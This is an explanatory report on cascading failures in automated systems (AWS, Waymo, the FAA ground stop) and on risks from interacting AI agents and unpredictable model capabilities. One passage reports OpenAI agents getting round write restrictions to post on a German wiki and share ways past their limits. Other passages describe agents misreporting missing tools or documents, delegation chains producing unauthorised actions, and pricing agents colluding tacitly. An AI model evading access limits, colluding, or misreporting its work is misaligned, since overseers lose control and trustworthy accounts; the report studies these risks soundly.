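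Politicians still disagree about what the blackout means for energy policy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that it raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, though the government and some experts reject the connection. In PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), ENTSO-E's president says the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The panel's evidence suggests, more narrowly, that the wind and solar plants contributed because of how their owners and regulators had set them up. ENTSO-E considers the remedies already technically feasible. Legal liability is also unsettled, because the panel left it to national authorities.

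### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its services in northern Virginia began to fail, and most took more than 14 hours to recover. AWS gives its account in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

The failure began in DNS, the internet's directory, which turns the name of a service into the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, runs on so many machines that AWS updates its directory entries automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly makes a new list of machines, and a second, the Enactor, enters the latest list in the directory. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that updates would continue if one stopped.

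Shortly before 11:48 pm, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again. Meanwhile the Planner issued many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into use. The slow Enactor then overwrote that list with its old one. At the same time, the second Enactor's usual clean-up, which deletes lists many generations out of date, deleted the old list that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's main entry in the directory empty and prevented every Enactor from making further updates, so staff had to repair the directory by hand.

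Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. AWS describes it as a "latent defect" in its DNS management system. Yet each Enactor followed its program, and testing one alone would not have exposed the problem, because it could occur only when at least two were running. AWS had added the other copies for resilience.

Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 am, but the outage continued. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases had lapsed while DynamoDB was unreachable. When EC2's management software tried to renew them all, the work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure, sustained by retries, and the engineers had no established procedure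 for it. At 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

The backlog then moved to the software that sends network settings to new virtual computers. AWS's health checks, which take faulty machines out of service, tested some of these computers before their settings had arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so working machines kept leaving and rejoining the service. This added load to the checking system, and the resulting delays caused it to remove still more capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 pm.

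AWS's engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's directory entry within 50 minutes, and the company published its summary by 24 October. This was by far the fastest full explanation of the four, perhaps because one company owned both the system and its records. The summary describes conventional automation and does not mention AI. There is little open dispute about it, but it is AWS's own account and does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

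### The stalled Waymo cars of December 2025

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the car first requests confirmation from a remote staff member and waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

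Waymo (2026) describes the sequence of events in a filing to its state regulator. Some lights were dark by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car needed outside help to continue. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

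Requesting remote help is a sensible precaution when a single car can't determine how to proceed. Remote staff can serve a large fleet if the cars get into difficulty at different times and for different reasons. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars. The power cut was a common cause that led hundreds of cars to send the same query on the same evening. There may also have been a feedback loop. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis, and suggested that a company that treats each car as independent may struggle to untangle them.

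The overload also affected the emergency services. KQED reports that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* puts the total at 31 calls. Waymo's filing presents the withdrawal of the cars as a response to street conditions, while in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor recalls phoning Waymo's chief executive to demand it.

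This is the only one of the four cases that directly involved AI, which drives the cars. But the bottleneck was a rule about when to ask for help and a limited number of people to answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software one. That distinction is hard to maintain because Waymo's remedies included both new software and changes to its emergency procedures.

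Waymo gave its basic explanation within three days but took 41 days to publish the figures. It had first claimed that they were confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The figures still do not show how many stops the dark lights caused. Waymo says that the total also includes stops due to congestion and other drivers' behaviour, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car really needed help. KQED mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it referred to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". Industry experts in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) raised the loss of mobile service as another possible factor. Waymo does not discuss it in its answer to the regulator.

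### A borderline case: the US ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The government stopped departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 pm. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the Federal Aviation Administration counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of them due to the stop. A ground stop protects people by halting the service, as does a railway signal that turns red at any fault.

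The latest official explanation comes from Bryan Bedford, the head of the agency, who testified to Congress on 1 December. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in a new fibre-optic line was preventing the router from working properly with the network. This caused a flood of signals over a backup copper line, which spread through the network to the control centres. The agency had earlier measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and traced them to El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas. The network settled once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both sites.

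The companies give different explanations. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre made worse, and has asked the manufacturer, Juniper, to change the software. Juniper says its router "functioned as it was configured by the installer". These accounts may all be partly true, since a flawed line could have exposed an incompatibility that a more cautious installer would have avoided. On the morning of Bedford's testimony, EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cited an unnamed person who had told the Washington Post that the cause had not been finally determined.

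If Bedford is right about the line, a component failed, so not every part worked as designed. But for a flawed line in Arkansas to cause trouble at 17 control centres, the network also had to let one site's connection attempts overload equipment elsewhere, including the backup copper line, so the spread was systemic. Bedford said he was surprised that a device in so remote a place could have this effect, and L3Harris said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. None of the official or company accounts gives AI a role, and routers that keep trying to connect are simple automation.

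### Did rushed repairs cause other outages that month?

Banks and Microsoft's Outlook email service also suffered outages that November, and some people suspected a link with AI. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column, describes one possible link. AI can find security flaws in old software faster than people can study them. Companies then rush to patch the flaws before attackers can use them, and a hasty patch may break something else. The column cites a Washington Sun report that banking executives and National Security Agency officials had told members of Congress that such patches contributed to some of that week's outages.

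The claim is unproven, because the columnists' account is third-hand and they don't say which outages or patches were involved. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the executives and officials might know things they cannot publish. An operator could settle the matter for a particular outage by publishing when it installed the patch, which flaw the patch corrected, who or what found that flaw, and whether removing the patch restored the service.

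The claim does not cover the ground stop, which VandeHei and Allen themselves attribute to the replacement of copper wires. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, reports that officials saw no sign of a cyberattack or of a link to the Microsoft outage earlier in the week. Even if the claim is true of the banks, AI would have contributed indirectly, by increasing the number of urgent changes people had to make, without controlling any of the systems that failed.

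### What the cases have in common

In all five events, a feature added for safety or reliability helped spread the problem. The seller's program tied its sales to volume to avoid swamping the market, and the Spanish generators disconnected to protect themselves. AWS ran spare Enactors, Waymo's cars requested confirmation before crossing, and the air traffic network had a backup line. Each of these features works when a single part has a problem of its own. They did harm when many parts reacted to the same condition, or when one part's reaction changed the conditions for the rest. This agrees with Perrow's suspicion of added safeguards, but it does not show that the systems would have been safer without them, and nobody has counted how often the same features prevented an accident.

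The explanations varied more than the failures did, both in how long they took and in who supplied them.

| Event | How fast the trouble grew | Time to the fullest official or company account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | about 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the pause | nearly 5 months | two regulators |
| Iberian blackout | 32 seconds from the first large loss | about 11 months | 49 experts from grid operators and regulators |
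| AWS outage | at once, then in stages over 14 hours | within 5 days | the operator |
| Waymo stoppages | about 5 hours from the first dark lights to the surge | 41 days | the operator, questioned by its regulator |
| US ground stop | minutes or hours, not yet clear | 18 days, not final | the agency and its contractor, who disagree |

Only the flash crash and the Iberian blackout were covered by large investigations that did not depend on a single operator. AWS, Waymo and L3Harris had reputations and contracts to protect, so their accounts may leave things out, even if their timelines are accurate. The flash crash and the Waymo stoppages are the purest examples of working parts that failed together. In the other three cases, investigators or operators also found a defect, a wrong setting or a flawed line.

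These cases are not suitable for estimating how common systemic failures are, because they were chosen for being large, well documented and already known to involve interactions. This excludes a fire confined to one bad transformer, or a cascade that an alert operator halted after two steps. The records have a similar bias. AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant effects, and European law requires an expert panel only for major grid incidents. Investigators who set out to map every contributing factor are also likely to find several, whatever the accident.

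We can learn even less about AI from this sample. One case in five directly involved an AI system, but that proportion reflects which systems people had connected to grids, markets and networks by the time of each failure.

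## What do learning systems and AI agents add to the danger?

Most of the automation in these cases followed fixed rules, as the selling program in the flash crash did. An engineer who knows such a rule can at least try to work out what many copies of it will do together. A system that learns changes its rule in response to results, and when several systems learn in the same environment, each is also learning about the others. AI agents built on language models also plan ahead and send each other messages in ordinary language, so one agent can pass a mistake to another in a plausible sentence.

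*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the resulting failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete. The report also lists seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures, including network effects and destabilising dynamics.

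### Learners that never settle

Game theorists model mutual adaptation as a game, in which each player's payoff depends on the actions of all the players. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and economists often assume that players end up at one. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found that even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors, two players who learn by repetition may never reach the equilibrium. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) explains that their strategies can instead change chaotically, so that two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different play. Chaotic and regular paths are finely interwoven, so nobody can predict which kind a given starting point will produce.

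*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that, despite this chaos, Sato's learners still earn the same average payoff over time as they would at equilibrium. The paper also shows that learning can become chaotic in a large, varied population whose members share a common resource and have closely aligned interests. In that case, they do worse on average than at equilibrium because they keep miscoordinating.

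Charging electric cars gives a simple picture of how this starts. Suppose a large fleet can charge in an early or a late hour, and the two are equally attractive when half the cars use each. Let x be the share that picks the early hour. After each night, every car multiplies its odds of picking that hour by e^(−s(x − ½)), which lowers the odds if the hour was crowded. The number s reflects how strongly each car reacts and how much congestion the fleet causes, so it rises with the size of the fleet. Close to an even split, one night of learning multiplies the deviation by about

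1 − s/4.

The same condition applies as for the 120 batteries, so the deviation dies away only if s is below 8. At s = 12, almost any uneven start leads to about 93 per cent of the cars charging early one night and 7 per cent the next, even though every car has learned sensibly from the previous night's queue.

These swings are at least regular, but learning can also be chaotic. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) examines a congestion game with two choices and a similar learning rule, for which earlier researchers had proved that chaos can occur. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) lists chaotic learning in auctions as well. Some forecasts are still possible under chaos. The first paper describes chaotic play by its invariant measure, which gives the share of time the system spends in each range of states over the long run.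 With such a description, a grid operator could predict how often the early hour will be overloaded, though not how many cars will charge early next Tuesday.

Adding players seems to make settling less likely. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied players who keep a score for every action. In each round, a player's score for an action changes as follows:

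new score = (1 − α) × old score + expected payoff of the action against the others' current strategies.

The player then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). The parameter α sets how fast players forget, and β sets how strongly they favour actions that have done well. The researchers drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. In simulations with three players and 20 actions each, some games settled quickly, some cycled, and some were chaotic. In the most chaotic games, the probability of a given action could vary over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

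Sanders and colleagues could not simulate larger games thoroughly, because a game with ten players who each have ten actions has 100 billion payoffs. They instead used an approximate mathematical analysis that becomes accurate when players have many actions. It indicates that the range of settings in which learning reliably converges to a single stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) reports similar behaviour in another many-player game and concludes that chaos is the norm in various competitive games.

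How far this applies to a real market or grid is uncertain, because the payoffs of an electricity market are not drawn at random and its designers can change them. Both papers also identify conditions that favour stability. Fast forgetting helps, because players whose scores fade drift back towards choosing evenly among their actions. The degree of competition matters too. A designer who controls how all the learners learn might therefore be able to keep the system in the stable range, but nobody has that control on an open market.

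### Different models, the same mistakes

AI models can also add to the danger by making the same mistakes. A hospital or bank may consult several models in the hope that one will catch another's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Some of this agreement is easy to explain, for example when both models were built from the same earlier model. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may reduce the number of errors but make those that remain less likely to be caught by another model.

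*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Yet a majority vote of 15 models was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The gap between the vote and the best model doesn't measure correlation by itself, because weak voters can lower a vote's accuracy even when their errors are independent. But if 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

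A wrong answer to one of these examination questions harms nobody, but in a critical application the same correlation could make many systems act at once. If the trading agents of twenty firms misread an announcement in the same way, they will all sell at the same time, even though no firm copied another and each tested its own agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite a recent experiment in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. Multiplying the agents' separate failure rates will therefore give a figure for the chance of joint failure that is far too low.

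### Errors passed from agent to agent

A mistake can also spread when the agents are different. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it, yet no single part seems to have failed. A system with several agents has more points where an error can be passed on in this way.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied handovers between agents that serve different people or organisations. They built 488 scenarios in which no agent could complete the task alone. The scenarios included legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each agent worked in its own sealed computing environment, with private documents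 and tools, and could reach the others only by message.

Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but in none of the runs did they go back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. The other agents accepted this, and no agent tried again. In a legal task, the lead agent recorded an expert's report as "not provided" when an agent it had never contacted had it. Lead agents also routinely submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

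Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the protocol connecting the agents does the checking. They designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the runs don't show how often failures would occur in ordinary business. The agents were capable of better, and some that succeeded compared their records line by line before filing them. A high overall score could hide poor conduct, because it gave credit for a finished task even if an agent had leaked confidential information along the way. Pan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in another 2026 experiment, where longer chains of delegation in some hierarchies of agents led to more unauthorised actions, even where the agents completed more of their tasks.

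### Conventions and channels that nobody designed

Groups of agents can also develop habits that no one gave them. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested this with a naming game. In each round, two agents from a population each choose a name from a short list and receive a reward if they match. They then play with other partners, remembering their recent rounds but not knowing what the population as a whole is doing. If a name happens to produce a few early matches, the agents that remember them have reason to choose it again, so its lead tends to grow until almost every agent uses it.

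The group's choice was often far from random. In populations of Llama 3 agents, an open model from Meta, all 40 runs with the letters Q and M ended with M, and all 40 with Alice and Bob ended with Alice. With F and J, 24 of the 40 runs ended with F, which could easily be chance. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they leaned towards A from the start and the group adopted it. Ashery and colleagues also report that a population can acquire a strong collective preference even when its members show none individually. Testing a single agent would miss such a preference. A shared name is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that groups adopt dangerous conventions as readily.

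Large populations of agents now exist outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post, opened in late January 2026. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), it grew from 149 agents on 30 January to over 27,000 by 5 February. It provides poor evidence of spontaneous conventions, though, because people operate the agents and may have told them what to write.

A case from the summer of 2026 is more informative, because the agents' developer had tried to prevent them from communicating. On 4 September, researchers connected with the Nightingale Collective published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a preliminary analysis of about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had been working on timed tasks that required online research, and were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write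 to it. They found a way to post on public sites, mainly a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki, and exchanged answers and ways round their restrictions. One agent reported success with another's technique 14 minutes after it was posted.

OpenAI has confirmed the core of this account. In a statement reproduced in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says its agents "wrote to several internet sites". It says it did not disclose the incident separately because it considered it similar to misalignment it had already reported, and it promises a framework for future disclosures. The evidence from the wider search for such activity is weaker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent posts to at least 14 websites, but most finds were small and many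 were unconfirmed.

The researchers could read the posts but not the agents' internal reasoning, and they don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. No critical service failed, but the case shows that restricting each agent's access may not isolate the agents from one another. An engineer who assumed that thousands of runs were separate would have been wrong about every run that used the wiki, and a technique that one agent discovered was available to all the others.

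### A constructed case: AI agents on a smart grid

Darius and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, combine many of these mechanisms in a scenario about a future electricity grid. They based the scenario on published research and did not observe or simulate a real grid.

In the scenario, AI agents work at every level of the electricity system. Inside each home, they run the heating, the washing machine, the solar panels and perhaps a battery, and a home energy manager coordinates these agents. A "virtual power plant" pools many homes and sells their combined capacity on the wholesale market, although some homes have their own agents trade there directly. Higher up, agents help human operators forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserves. Others trade electricity across borders.

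Trouble begins with herding, when several trading agents that scan the news classify a hopeful forecast about renewable energy as a signal to buy. (This is an odd trigger, since plentiful wind would normally make electricity cheaper, but a forecast of scarcity would work just as well.) Their purchases raise the price slightly, so agents and people who follow price trends buy too, which raises it further. The trade press reports the rise, the news-scanning agents pick up the reports, and the loop repeats. The price collapses when a power station fails, the weather changes or enough traders take their profits. Darius and colleagues argue that a brief spell of imitation could be enough to cause this, and don't claim that well-made agents would follow a trend indefinitely.

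Prices can also become too stable. Suppose one company's agent raises its asking price slightly. A competitor's agent, which has learned to maximise profit, raises its own price because it can keep its customers and earn more from each. The higher price has increased the first agent's profit, so it keeps that price or raises it further. Both companies end up charging close to what a monopolist would, although no manager agreed to fix prices. The paper's evidence comes from outside wholesale electricity markets. It cites a simulation by Paudel and Das of competing charging stations for electric cars, whose learned prices scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on the researchers' index of tacit collusion, and US litigation over RealPage, whose software allegedly helped landlords align their rents.

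The next stage mixes three kinds of agent. Trend-followers amplify price movements, while contrarians damp them by selling when prices look too high and buying when they look too low. Manipulators make small purchases that look like the start of a trend, wait for the trend-followers to push up the price, and then sell. Darius and colleagues expect this mixture to produce a chaotic series of bubbles. That is possible, but they don't calculate how many contrarians would keep the market calm.

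Agents can develop their own signals while learning to keep the grid stable. In the experiments reviewed, these signals improve coordination but carry little information beyond what the task requires. A small change in the task or the team can therefore make them useless, and people find them hard to interpret.

The weakest step in the scenario is the one from market prices to the electricity supply. Darius and colleagues write that wild prices would threaten the supply, but give few details of how. Batteries are one possible route. If agents that buy together also charge their batteries together, their herding puts a sudden load on the grid, much like the synchronised devices in the earlier example. Whether that load is dangerous depends on its size, the operators' reserves and the limits on each connection, and the scenario has no figures for any of these.

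### How worried should anyone be?

A sceptic can fairly say that nobody has yet shown interacting AI agents causing a major failure of a critical system. The chaos results are about idealised learners, nothing is at stake in the naming game, and the smart grid is a thought experiment. Many deployed systems consist of a few agents run by one company, which can set their goals, read their messages and switch them off. We may learn little about such systems from experiments on thousands of independent agents.

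Agents can interact in unintended ways even when they all have the same operator. The agents on the German wiki all belonged to OpenAI, yet they communicated for weeks in a way the company had not intended. Systems with several operators are also becoming easier to build, because developers now have standard protocols that let agents contact one another across companies.

The sceptic also argues that agents can find and repair faults as well as cause them. An agent can monitor thousands of signals at once and respond before a person has read the first alarm. In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) propose agents that watch for coordination failures, undo recent actions and return a system to an earlier safe state. But they present these as research problems and warn that extra checks use a lot of computing power and energy. A monitoring agent built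 on the same model as the agents it monitors may also make the same mistakes, and a repair can make an incident worse, as Hochstein expects.

Expert opinion offers some guide to how this danger compares with others from AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, one of which was multi-agent risk. It did not make the top five for expected severity over the next five years. Those were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. ("Competitive dynamics" here means developers who rush out unsafe systems to beat their rivals, rather than competition between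 agents.)

The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including those outside the top five, more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance without new precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The definition of a catastrophe was also broad. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a severe market crash could cause without injuring anyone.

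## Can anyone predict what the next generation of models will do?

The experts in that survey were forecasting the effects of AI as a whole. The operator of a power grid or a hospital has a narrower question, which is what a new model will do when a supplier substitutes it for the old one. This happens often. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November. Engineers can check a replacement valve against the old one's specification, but a new model has no comparable specification, and its developer learns much of what it can do by testing it after training.

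### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, because those models all lack it. Their appendix lists 137 examples, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The survey also describes an earlier finding by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that a model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly with scale, while scores on individual tasks often jump.

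Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose a model earns a mark only if it gets all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the mark with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each step is right | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | below 0.01% |
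| 0.9 | 35% | below 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

If accuracy on single steps rose steadily from 80 to 99 per cent, someone who graded only whole answers to the 100-step task would see no improvement for most of that range, then a sudden new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with smoother measures, most of the jumps disappeared, though *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some could be real.

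Later work suggests that a few jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Scores still rose sharply only after the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The 2025 study of small models also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

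For many critical applications, it hardly matters who is right. If an engineer asks for a ten-step plan to isolate a power line, and step seven would energise a line that someone is repairing, the plan fails even if the other nine steps are correct. Because these applications are all-or-nothing, the jump in the table reflects a change in how useful the model is for them.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests a way to predict such a jump. A forecaster can measure the chance of getting a single step right, extend that smoother curve, and calculate the chance of getting every step right. But the single-step forecast has to be very precise. If it is 0.95, plus or minus 0.01, the chance of getting ten steps right could be anywhere from 54 to 66 per cent. The steps also may not be independent. If mistakes cluster in the same runs, more runs will be entirely right than the table shows.

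### Average capability

A forecast can be about the next model's average capability, its success on a particular task, or its dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when it could act in more than one way. Average capability has the longest record. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature had improved by about 6 points a year.

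A forecaster who extended the older trend from June 2024 would have predicted a best score of about 142 two years later. The actual best score was 162, so the forecast would have been about 20 points too low, an error as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking it against later scores. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine from the data how fast progress was going. The fourth measure, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. No one drew the two lines beforehand, and they fit well because the researchers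 already knew when reasoning models had arrived.

More recent scores cast doubt on the newer trend too. Extending it from Fable 5's score in June gives about 168 for November 2026, but Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed Fable 5.2 at 174, about five months ahead of the trend. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the scores shift between editions. The same newsletter listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, while an earlier Epoch AI page, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, listed it at 166. Still, Anthropic's own version of the index also suggests faster growth than the trend. It rises from 169.9 for Fable 5 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2, or about 23 points a year.

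It is also unclear what a six-point lead means. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale. A rise from 168 to 174 may therefore reflect a larger or smaller change in what a model can do than a rise from 130 to 136.

### Why forecasts from computing power fail

Wei and colleagues measured scale partly by the amount of computation used in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks this has become a poor guide, as he explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). According to a Chinese press report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argues that better algorithms, rather than more computation, have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced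 the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier models. Kaplan adds that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training.

These are one company's statements about its own models. If they are right, large new data centres, which are hard to hide, have become a less useful warning sign for outsiders, because models may also improve through training methods that exist only in a company's code. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that bring little or no benefit in small training runs but a large benefit in big ones, so developers who test them only at small scale can be surprised too.

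OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers another indicator, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. This stage comes before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. Pretraining loss covers a wide range of abilities in a single number, doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and is available early. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining loss and not pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough.

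Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects that it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model. These figures also pose a problem for *Understanding Emergent Abilities*, which proposed defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears. That definition may work for models that have completed only the first stage of training, but it could not have predicted the difference between o3 and GPT-4o.

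The amount of ability gained from a given drop in loss also seems to vary over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

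All these trends could break again soon. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

### Success on a particular task

A hospital needs to know whether a model will read a particular scan correctly, not just how well it performs on average. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that developers should put this kind of predictability ahead of raw performance. One method in their research programme uses a second model, called an assessor, trained on records of the first model's successes and failures. For each new case, the assessor estimates the chance that the first model will give a valid answer, so the operator can pass doubtful cases to a person.

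A simple version of such a prediction is already built into some capability scores. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, the chance is 73 per cent. If an update raises the model's ability by another 2, the chance becomes 95 per cent.

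When a is positive, a higher θ raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, so the formula cannot describe an update that makes a model better on average but worse at some tasks. Real models do differ in this way. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). A company that switched to GPT-6 Astra for programming because of its overall score might have got worse results.

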